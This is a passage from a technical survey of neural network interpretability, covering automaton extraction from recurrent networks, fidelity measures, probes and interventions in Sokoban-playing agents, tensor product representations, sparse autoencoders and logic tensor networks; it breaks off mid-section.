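Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, were among the first to extract finite state automata from trained networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide each unit's range into q equal intervals, which splits the state space of N units into q^N cells. They start in the cell that contains the network's initial state, feed the network each symbol in turn, and record which cell the new state falls into. Each new cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the first hidden state found in a cell represents it in later steps. The search ends when every transition leads to a cell already visited. A standard algorithm then minimises the automaton by merging states that give the same outputs for every continuation.

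Setting q = 4 divides the parity unit's range into four cells, with boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The initial state, 0.3, lies in the third cell. An input of 0 moves it to the fourth cell, and a 1 moves it to the first. After that, a 0 leaves the state in its cell and a 1 moves it between the first and fourth cells. The extracted machine therefore has three states, but the third and fourth cells are both accepting and have the same transitions, so merging them gives the two-state parity machine.

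A badly placed cell boundary can produce the wrong automaton. Suppose the unit starts at 0.1 and the analyst uses three cells, so the middle one runs from −0.33 to 0.33. The first symbol moves the unit to 0.20 or −0.20, both still in the middle cell, so the search stops with a one-state machine that accepts everything. Two cells would have given the right answer, so a finer grid is not always better.

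The grid also grows too quickly for large networks, since dividing the range of each of 50 units into two intervals gives about 10¹⁵ cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this grid on GRUs with 50 to 500 units per layer in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states, and could process almost no strings of length 1,000 to the end.

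A common alternative is to cluster the recorded hidden states, for example by k-means, and use the clusters as cells. The analyst must choose the number of clusters. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that limiting this number, or how much of the state space is searched, can lower fidelity.

Different values of q can produce different machines from one network. Omlin and Giles choose the smallest machine consistent with the training strings. This is sensible for recovering the language behind the data but less so for explaining the network, because a machine chosen to match the correct labels may hide the network's mistakes.

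*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) revives clustering to build transducers, which are automata that also write an output string. When hidden states in one cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol, the method keeps the most common transition and splits states to resolve the conflicts. The paper also cites Casey's (1996) theorem that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the language's automaton. This gives clustering a theoretical basis, but only for such networks.

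### Machines that form during training

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) tracked how an automaton for computing parity formed during training. They trained a 100-unit network on all strings of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data, giving each distinct hidden state its own automaton state. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the training set. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, the error fell suddenly for strings of every length, and the network went on to compute parity correctly for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

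Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity. If two nearby hidden states need the same output and one already produces it, moving the second state closer to the first improves the second's prediction. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if they require the same outputs for every continuation in the data, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. The theory also predicts that merging needs enough training data and small enough initial weights.

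Many pairs that could have merged did not, so the final machine had far more than two states. Minimising it gave the parity machine. The minimised machine describes what the network computes, but it doesn't show that the network represents "even" in several different ways.

The approach worked less well on a transformer trained on modular subtraction. Merging was clear in its attention patterns but not in its hidden states.

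### Asking the network questions

Weiss and colleagues do not choose the cells in advance. They use L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton through two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query tests whether the teacher accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, requests a counterexample, which is a string the machine gets wrong.

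For parity, L* needs only five membership queries. The teacher accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state. The teacher then rejects 10 and accepts 11, which completes the transition table.

If the teacher instead accepts strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three, it rejects both 10 and 11. L* then proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without any 1s. The string 111 is a counterexample, so L* appends a 1 to each string and checks whether the teacher accepts the result. The teacher accepts 11 followed by 1 but rejects 1 followed by 1, so L* adds a separate state for 11, and the new three-state machine is correct.

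A trained network can directly answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues answer these with a coarse partition of the hidden states, which begins as a single cell. They explore the cells as in the older method while following the proposed machine in parallel. Sometimes two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the machine. L* proposes only machines without redundant states, so there must be a continuation that makes the machine accept one string and reject the other. They append it to both strings and run the results through the network. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the machine, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and they train a classifier to split it in two.

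This procedure never returns a false counterexample, and every state in the final machine reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. But the machine and the partition may agree and both still be wrong. To avoid stopping too early, the procedure makes the first split much finer than later ones and starts with one accepted and one rejected string.

### Languages and sizes

The usual benchmark is the seven Tomita grammars, regular languages over 0 and 1 whose automata have at most five states. One of them, for example, requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each grammar and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

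They then generated 54 random languages with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five letters, trained a network on each, and allowed 30 seconds for extraction. The method finished with exactly the target language in 36 cases. The table shows the results for the ten-state languages, with three networks per row. Fidelity is the average agreement between the extracted automaton and the network on random strings.

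| Network | Units per layer | States extracted | Fidelity, length 10 | Fidelity, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| GRU | 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 100% | 99.93% |
| GRU | 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 50 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.96% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 100 | 10, 10, 11 | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| LSTM | 500 | 10, 9, 10 | 92.30% | 93.43% |

The machine's size depends mostly on the language and hardly at all on the number of units, which is the method's main advantage over a grid. The lower fidelity in the last row probably comes from the nine-state machine, which has one state fewer than its target.

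### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

The same method found mistakes in the three networks below, which had classified every training and test string correctly. For each network, the table gives one string it wrongly accepted and the size of the last machine L* proposed within the 400-second time limit.

| Task | Training and test strings | Wrongly accepted | States in last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
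| Simple email addresses (LSTM) | 42,000 | `25.net` | 134 |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters (LSTM) | 22,000 | `aca11` | 118 |
| Lists without nesting (GRU) | 22,000 | `[0,F` | 441 |

The first string has no @ sign, the second lacks the digits 2 to 5, and the third has an unclosed bracket. In the same 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples for the email network beyond the one supplied at the start.

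In the digit task, L* produced the correct machine for the intended language after 9.5 seconds, and this machine agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. The search took another 85 seconds to find `aca11`, which the network accepts and the machine rejects, so the machine was not a correct explanation of the network. The later machine, with 118 states, agreed with the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of random strings, but few people could read it. For the email network, even a machine with 134 states did little better than chance on the training set.

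### What a fidelity score measures

Let R(w) be the network's output for a string w, A(w) the machine's output, and D the distribution from which the test strings come. Then

$$\text{fidelity}_D(A) = \Pr_{w \sim D}\big[A(w) = R(w)\big]$$

A fidelity score therefore has no meaning without its D. Suppose a network computes parity correctly on every string except those that contain ten 1s in a row, which it always gets wrong. Only about 0.6% of random 20-symbol strings contain such a run, so the two-state parity machine has a fidelity of 99.4% on random strings of that length. Its fidelity is zero on strings that contain the run. About 38% of random 1,000-symbol strings contain one, so fidelity there falls to about 62%, although neither the network nor the machine has changed.

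Adding test strings from D has limited value. If a machine agrees with the network on n independent strings from D, the analyst can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate under D is below about 3/n. After a thousand agreements, the machine could still be wrong on three strings per thousand, and the test provides little evidence about strings that D almost never produces. When Weiss and colleagues applied k-means to the email network, they got a machine that rejects every string. Its fidelity on uniformly random strings would be high, because hardly any random string looks like an email address. A search for counterexamples is more informative because it looks for strings on which the machine and the network disagree.

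Fidelity also measures only whether outputs agree. L* builds its states from the network's outputs, so a machine with high fidelity need not match how the hidden states are organised. An experimenter could test for a match by finding two strings that lead to the same machine state, swapping their hidden states in the network, and continuing with the same symbols. If the machine describes the mechanism, the swap should not change any later output. Swapping hidden states that correspond to different machine states should change the outputs as the machine predicts.

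### Weighted automata

For one class of recurrent network, an automaton can match the network exactly. A weighted automaton with n states keeps a vector of n numbers and has one n × n matrix for each symbol. It starts from a vector h₀, multiplies by the matrix for each symbol it reads, and computes its output from the result with a fixed weight vector ω:

$$f(w_1 \dots w_k) = \omega^\top A_{w_k} \cdots A_{w_1} h_0$$

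In a second-order network without tanh, each new activation is a weighted sum of products of one state unit and one input unit:

$$h_i(n+1) = \sum_{j,a} T_{ija}\, h_j(n)\, p_a(n)$$

If each symbol has its own input unit, only the unit for the current symbol a is 1, and the sum reduces to multiplication by a matrix with entries T_ija. This is the weighted automaton's update, so the two models are the same, with one automaton state per hidden unit. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) stated this equivalence. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) used it to derive a learning algorithm with guarantees for networks that read continuous vectors.

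A weighted automaton needs only one state to compute parity. It starts with the value 1 and multiplies it by 1 for each 0 in the string and by −1 for each 1, so the result is 1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd.

The exact match between a linear network and a weighted automaton has perfect fidelity and completeness, but it does little to explain what the hidden states mean. The automaton's states are as arbitrary as the network's units, and the extracted automaton is the original network in different notation.

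The result is relevant to the recurrent layers in current language models. If a layer's keys, values and gates depended only on the current token, each token would update the layer's state by a fixed linear map plus a constant, which a weighted automaton can do with one additional state. Such a layer could not compute parity by flipping a sign, because with keys of length 1 its update multiplies by numbers between 0 and 1, never by −1. In practice, the keys, values and gates usually depend on earlier tokens too, because other layers have already mixed in the context.

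### Counting, nested brackets and large vocabularies

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth. Suppose a machine has k states. There are k + 1 strings of 0 to k opening brackets, so two of them, with i and j brackets, must lead to the same state. If i closing brackets follow, the machine must accept both strings or reject both, although only the first is balanced.

A finite automaton can handle nested brackets up to a fixed depth. With one kind of bracket, a maximum depth of 8 requires 10 states: nine for the possible depths (0 to 8) and one for strings that have already failed. With three kinds, the states must also record the order of the open brackets, so the same maximum depth requires 9,842 states.

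Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced brackets of one kind, mixed with letters and nested up to depth 11. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample typically increased that depth by one. The query method reached depth 8 on both networks within 400 seconds, with 99.98% fidelity on the training strings. With random sampling in place of the partition, L* reached only depths 2 and 3, with fidelities of 87% and 94%, because random strings rarely contain balanced nested brackets. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, after which the next automaton no longer matched balanced brackets at any depth.

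A machine that works to depth 8 does not show whether the network counts or has learned each depth separately. The time limit may have stopped the extraction before the network's own limit appeared. Fixed-point analysis could help tell these apart, since a counter should move the state by a similar amount for each bracket. A weighted automaton can also describe a counter directly. It keeps the vector (1, c), where c is the count, and adds the first number to the second for an opening bracket and subtracts it for a closing one. This shows whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, but not whether a closing bracket came before its opening bracket.

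Strictly speaking, every network that runs on a computer is a finite automaton, because its numbers have limited precision. But 100 units of 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, which is too many for the automaton to be a useful explanation of the network.

L* needs many queries when the vocabulary is large, because it has to determine where each symbol leads from each state. A machine with 100 states and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 million transitions, and L* checks each of them with every continuation it uses to tell states apart. The largest alphabet in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues had 38 symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses lattice automata, in which one transition can cover a set of inputs, such as a range of values. The method can therefore handle very large or infinite alphabets, including for networks that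 read vectors of real numbers. It learns from recorded examples instead of queries.

### Rules in neurosymbolic research

An automaton is a set of rules, such as "if the state is even and the next symbol is 1, the new state is odd". Neurosymbolic researchers, who combine neural networks with logic, use the broader term "rule extraction" for any search for readable logical rules that accurately describe a trained network. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes extraction as part of a cycle in which researchers give a network rules, train it on data, extract what it has learned, and repeat. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses automata learning to initialise recurrent models.

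Some networks can be translated into logic exactly. d'Avila Garcez and Odense cite Hopfield networks, recurrent networks with symmetric connections that settle into states of locally minimal energy. Pinkas showed that each one corresponds to a set of weighted rules in penalty logic, where violating a rule costs its weight. For example, let A and B be units with values 0 or 1. The rule "if A then B", with weight 2, has the cost

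$$2A(1 - B) = 2A - 2AB$$

The rule "if A then B" can be written as the penalty 2A − 2AB, where each unit is 1 when on and 0 when off. The penalty is 2 when A is on and B is off, and zero otherwise. It is also the energy of a network with a connection of strength 2 between the units and a threshold of 2 on A, so an analyst can read the rule from the weights.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that proving such a correspondence does not always provide a practical way to translate a network. They also point out that without restrictions on how states represent logical statements, any network can represent any set of rules. If the analyst may label hidden states freely, finding rules that fit is no evidence about the network. The labels therefore have to come from something independent, such as the inputs or the network's later behaviour.

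Extraction from language models is still largely infeasible. In an article from December 2025, d'Avila Garcez calls knowledge extraction the main bottleneck of the neurosymbolic cycle and says it is daunting, "if not impossible", for large language models because of their size. d'Avila Garcez proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training instead. Barez and colleagues liken the early work on automata to recent searches for circuits in language models, which also try to describe a mechanism formally but usually cover one behaviour at a time.

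d'Avila Garcez also argues that extracted rules can extend beyond the training data. One example is the rule that if tower A is taller than tower B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. It applies to any number of towers, and repeated use does not accumulate numerical error. This is a real advantage for someone who wants to reason with the rule. As an explanation of the network, however, the rule is supported only where someone has measured its fidelity. The parity machine is correct for strings of any length, but the network it came from may not be.

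## Probes, roles and fillers, and sparse features

Automaton extraction assigns each whole hidden state to a node of a machine. Other methods split a hidden state into parts, and they differ in what the analyst has to assume. A probe is trained on labelled states to detect a concept the analyst chose in advance. In a role-filler analysis, the analyst guesses a structure, such as "six symbols in six positions", and writes the state as a sum with one term for each symbol in its position. A sparse autoencoder requires no labels or guessed structure, only the assumption that few features are active at once, and the analyst then has to work out what each feature means.

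### Probes and interventions

A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, w_k · h + b_k, where h is the hidden state, and picks the answer with the highest score. The analyst fits the weights by logistic regression on labelled states and leaves the network unchanged. Each w_k is a direction in state space, so an experimenter can add w_k to the state, let the network continue, and check whether the network behaves as if k were true. This edit pushes the state one way along a single direction, whereas a conceptor rescales many directions at once.

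Several teams have done this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of its moves' effects. The network has three LSTM layers. Each layer updates three times before every move and keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for each square of the board.

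Their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The labels, which included "never", came from what the agent did later in the level. Each probe had only 160 weights and used only one square's channels, yet it did far better than a probe trained on the board itself, so the network must have computed most of the prediction itself. Adding the channels of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves better.

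To test whether the agent used these plans, the team built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 with routes for the agent and 200 with routes for a box. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

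| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random vectors also often redirected the agent, with success rates that varied widely between sets. In the third layer, the gap is large for both kinds of route.

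Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network. They used standard levels that greedy play cannot solve, and changed the state only as far as necessary to raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p$$

Here p is the probe's weight vector for the desired answer. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future (its F1 score) with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. In the best case, an edit counts as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without trapping a box.

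| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the one for the agent's direction, and neither gives much control over the network. The box-direction probe is the only one with strong evidence that the network uses the information being decoded. The two experiments on the agent's direction made different edits, which could explain why the figure here is so far below the 98.8% above. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, at every step, in levels designed to have a workable alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan.

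The box probe also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The circling apparently gives the network time to finish its plan. During these circles, the decoded plan's F1 rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at the same stage of other levels. When the team made the agent stand still instead of circling, it still followed its original path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

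### When single channels beat the probe

A probe combines whatever channels help it predict, including ones that merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the 2024 network's 96 channels one by one. They could interpret many of them directly. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Editing the channels for box movement changed the action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe, a difference within the margin of error. For agent movement, the channels were clearly better, at 53.2% compared with 20.7%.

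The team then erased the state that selected channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing it in the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while erasing it in 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered the share by 41.3%. The plan is therefore much closer to a localist code than one would infer from a probe over all channels, although several channels together encode each direction.

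Knowing what the channels represent also made it possible to interpret the weights. Some connections extend a route by copying activity in a "right" channel one square to the right. Others remove a route that leads nowhere by carrying negative activity back from a wall. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is a stronger test than redirecting a single move, because it uses the explanation to predict behaviour far outside the training data.

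The account is still incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and a linear combination of board features and future moves correlates at only 0.66 with the activity of the box-movement channels. The team treats such figures as lower bounds because the channels also represent plans that the agent considers and rejects.

Fidelity is harder to judge because most probes do not predict the network's output. Taufeeque and colleagues provided an exception in 2024 by replacing the network's final layers with probes that predict its next action. On medium-difficulty levels, the probes chose the same move as the original network 77.9% of the time. The replacement could also process boards of any size, but differing on about one move in five is a serious infidelity in a game with irreversible mistakes.

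### Binding fillers to roles

Separate directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" are not enough to represent a sentence, because their sum is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced a remedy in 1987, the tensor product representation. Each item (a filler) has a vector f, each position (a role) has a vector r, and the structure is the sum

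$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix whose entry in row m and column n is the mth number in f times the nth number in r.

Let the fillers be a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 2), and let the roles "first" and "second" be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1). The sequence a, b becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

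The sequence b, a becomes the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Both matrices have the same first column, a + b, and the second column distinguishes the two orders. Written out row by row, the matrix for a, b is the four-unit hidden state (1, −1, 3, 2), in which no single unit represents an item or a position.

Decoding requires a vector for each role that has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the others. Here these are u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix for a, b by u₁ gives (1 + 1, 3 − 2) = (2, 1), which is a. Multiplying it by u₂ gives (−1, 2), which is b. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. With more roles than role dimensions, decoding is only approximate.

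Subtracting b ⊗ r₂ from the code for a, b and adding a ⊗ r₂ gives the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), which is exactly the code for a, a.

### Replacing an encoder with a formula

The states of an ordinary recurrent network may have the form of tensor product representations, even though no one designed the network to compute them. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested this on pairs of GRUs in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). In each pair, an encoder read up to six digits into a single 60-number state, and a decoder produced an output from that state. The team fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a final matrix M so that M applied to the flattened sum of the filler-role tensor products came as close as possible to the encoder's state. They then gave the fitted vector to the unchanged decoder in place of the encoder's state and counted how often the whole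 output was correct.

The analyst has to specify the roles. A digit's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, both together, or its two neighbours. If every digit has the same role, the sum records only which digits occur (a "bag of words"). The team compared these guesses on several tasks, including interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the two ends of the sequence.

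| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The differences are consistent with what each task requires. Reversing depends on distance from the end, and interleaving depends on distance from both ends. Sorting doesn't depend on order, and the sorting network seems to have dropped most of the information about it. The neighbour scheme has far more roles than the scheme that combines both positions but does much worse on the first three tasks, so the good fits do not come merely from having more parameters.

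No scheme fitted a network that read the digits in both directions, but that network got only 83% of its outputs right. For four networks that encode English sentences, a bag of words fitted nearly as well as any structured scheme on most tasks. Every scheme was a poor fit for one of these, Skip-thought, on a test of logical inference between sentences. A poor fit may mean that the network has no systematic structure, or that the analyst guessed the wrong roles.

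*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) added the causal test. In GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved letters, the researchers swapped one letter's term for another, as in the edit above, and the output changed correctly almost every time. They also applied the method to GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter transformer, on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time. One edit moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject without changing any word of the prompt.

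### One structure behind several methods

If states have this form, the formula explains why other interpretability methods should work, and Zhang and McCoy derive several of them from it. In the two-item example, the score for "the first item is a" is the dot product of a with the decoded filler. This is a linear probe on the four units with weights (2, −2, 1, −1), and it requires no training. It gives 5 for the sequence a, b and 0 for b, a.

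They built probes in this way for their copying and reversing networks, and the results largely matched those of trained probes. In the GRUs and LSTMs, the constructed probes did poorly at the same positions as the trained ones, possibly because the final matrix compresses a large tensor product into a smaller state, and a linear map cannot always undo that compression. The formula also predicts that changing the middle symbol of a sequence from 1 to 5 should shift the state by the same amount whatever the other symbols are. In the recurrent networks, analogies of this kind picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time.

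These successes support the claim that a network adds up one vector for each combination of symbol and position, but not the stronger claim that it forms those vectors as tensor products, reusing the vectors for "C" and "third place" to represent "C in third place". Analogies, probes and edits would work just as well if every combination had its own unrelated vector. The fitted model could also match such a network exactly, because with enough dimensions its final matrix can send each combination to any vector.

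McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations while fitting their 2026 model and tested it on sequences that contained them. If the network stored combinations separately, the fitted model could at best place the known symbols and guess the order of the rest, which would succeed once in n! tries for n unseen combinations. On average, the fitted models did much better than this for every network, including the GRUs, except a transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is the best evidence that the networks share parts between combinations.

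A tensor product model that fits well does not show which role-filler code the network uses. In the onion code, small GRUs multiply each symbol's vector, unit by unit, by a scale for its position. Those products are the diagonal entries of a tensor product, so a final matrix can pick them out, and the model would fit an onion code as well as a code with a separate subspace for each position. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that some role-filler code is present. They do not claim to explain how the network builds it.

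Their accuracy measure also differs from fidelity, because it counts correct outputs instead of outputs that match the network's. One experiment used a separate decoder to rebuild complex sentences from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the real states and 96% with the fitted ones, so its outputs must have differed on at least a quarter of the sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the formula is a clean version of a structure the model realises with noise. That may well be true, but a formula that removes most of the mistakes cannot predict when they will happen.

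### Sparse autoencoders

When nobody knows which concepts or roles to look for, a sparse autoencoder offers a way to start from the states alone. It is a small network, trained separately, that turns a hidden state h into a list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D f + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

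where the columns of D have length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most strengths end up at zero for any given state. There can be many more features than units, which is why researchers use the method on states that may be in superposition. A feature consists of a direction, one column of D, together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. A person names it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

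The penalty makes the estimated feature strengths too small. If a state contains one feature at strength 1, the training objective is lowest when the estimated strength is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for a λ of 0.2. A common variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

More seriously, sparsity can favour features that a person would not choose. Suppose a network represents "red" and "circle" by perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If an autoencoder has a separate feature for each, the sparsity penalty on a red circle is 2λ. With a single "red circle" feature, the penalty is only 1.41λ, because the combined direction has length √2. If the autoencoder has four features and is trained on only four coloured shapes, its loss is therefore lowest with one feature per coloured shape, even though the network has separate directions for colour and shape.

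Zhang and McCoy tested how well sparse features match known concepts, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For each concept, a pair such as "actor as subject", they measured how reliably a feature was more active when the concept was present than when it was absent. The table compares autoencoders trained on states alone with ones constructed from a fitted tensor product, for four of the six transformers tested.

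| Model | Variation explained: trained | Constructed | Match to concepts: trained | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 97.9% | 91.6% | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.3% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The trained autoencoders rebuilt all these states about equally well, but their match to the concepts varied widely, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has captured the concepts. The constructed versions had an advantage in this comparison because they were built using the list of concepts. Neither score measures fidelity, which would require putting the rebuilt state back into the model and comparing its outputs with the original ones.

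Causal evidence supports some individual features. McCoy and colleagues cite a language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers strengthened the feature for it. But Barez and colleagues list several ways whole dictionaries fail: some features never become active, others duplicate each other, and one concept may split into several features or be absorbed by a more specific one. The features also change with the random seed, and Zhang and McCoy cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose on autoencoders that learn different features from the same data. A label that depends on the seed may still describe a direction the network uses, but the dictionary as a whole is not a unique account of the network.

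### Sparse features in recurrent states

All the autoencoder results above come from transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures as an open problem. Known properties of recurrent states suggest where an autoencoder could go wrong.

In an onion code with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence a, b, a gives the state (1.01, 0.1). An autoencoder with one feature for each symbol would represent this state as a at strength 1.01 and b at 0.1. For the sequence a, b, the strengths would be 1 and 0.1. The features are sparse and easy to name, and they rebuild the state almost perfectly, but the third symbol changes the strength of a by only 0.01. A reconstruction that explains 98% of the variation could lose that difference, even though the network later outputs the third symbol.

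When a network's memory of an input rotates, the direction that represents the input changes at each step. The autoencoder then needs a separate feature for each number of steps since the input appeared, and the dictionary doesn't show that these features represent the same input. In a linear network, the analyst could link them by multiplying each feature's direction by the recurrent weight matrix W and checking whether the result points along another feature's direction.

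The role-filler view may be a better starting point for the matrix states of current recurrent language models. Their layers write a key times a value, k vᵀ, into the state, and this is a tensor product with the key as role and the value as filler. McCoy and colleagues mention a related link that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber drew in 2021 between tensor products and the memory of transformers. If the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, and nothing has faded, multiplying the state by a key returns its value exactly, as with u₁ and u₂ above. With 100 distinct keys and 100 distinct values, an autoencoder trained on the whole matrix might need 10,000 features, one for each pair, whereas separate dictionaries for keys and values would need 200. The analyst would still have to find out whether a trained model's keys correspond to roles that a person could name.

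## Logic tensor networks and symbols built in from the start

The designer of a logic tensor network chooses names before training, writes rules that use them, and trains the network to make those rules as true as possible. Nobody has to search for names afterward.

### Grounding

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, introduced the approach with a language called Real Logic. Like ordinary first-order logic, it has constants that name individuals ("Ann"), functions ("the father of"), predicates for properties and relations ("smokes", "is a friend of"), connectives such as "and", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is some". A grounding G connects these symbols to numbers:

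$$G(c) \in \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad G(f): \mathbb{R}^{mn} \to \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad G(P): \mathbb{R}^{mn} \to [0,1]$$

Each constant c becomes a vector of n numbers, which the designer can fix, for example as the pixels of an image, or leave to be learned during training. A function f with m arguments maps m vectors to another vector, and a predicate P with m arguments maps m vectors to a degree of truth. This assignment is called "grounding", though logicians normally use the word for replacing variables with constants.

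In the original design, every predicate has the form

$$G(P)(v) = \sigma\big(u^\top \tanh(v^\top W^{[1:k]} v + V v + b)\big)$$

Here v is the arguments' vectors joined end to end. W contains k square matrices, and each gives a weighted sum of products of two entries of v. The predicate "friend" can therefore depend on a combination of one person's third number and another person's fifth. V adds weighted sums of single entries, and b is a constant. u combines the k results into one number, which the sigmoid function σ maps to between 0 and 1. In a later paper, also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) allow any trainable function with outputs between 0 and 1, and mostly use ordinary layered networks.

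### Connectives and quantifiers

Fuzzy logic supplies formulas for combining degrees of truth. Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product versions:

$$\neg a = 1 - a, \quad a \wedge b = ab, \quad a \vee b = a + b - ab, \quad a \to b = 1 - a + ab$$

A variable stands for a finite list of examples, so a quantifier is a kind of average over n degrees of truth:

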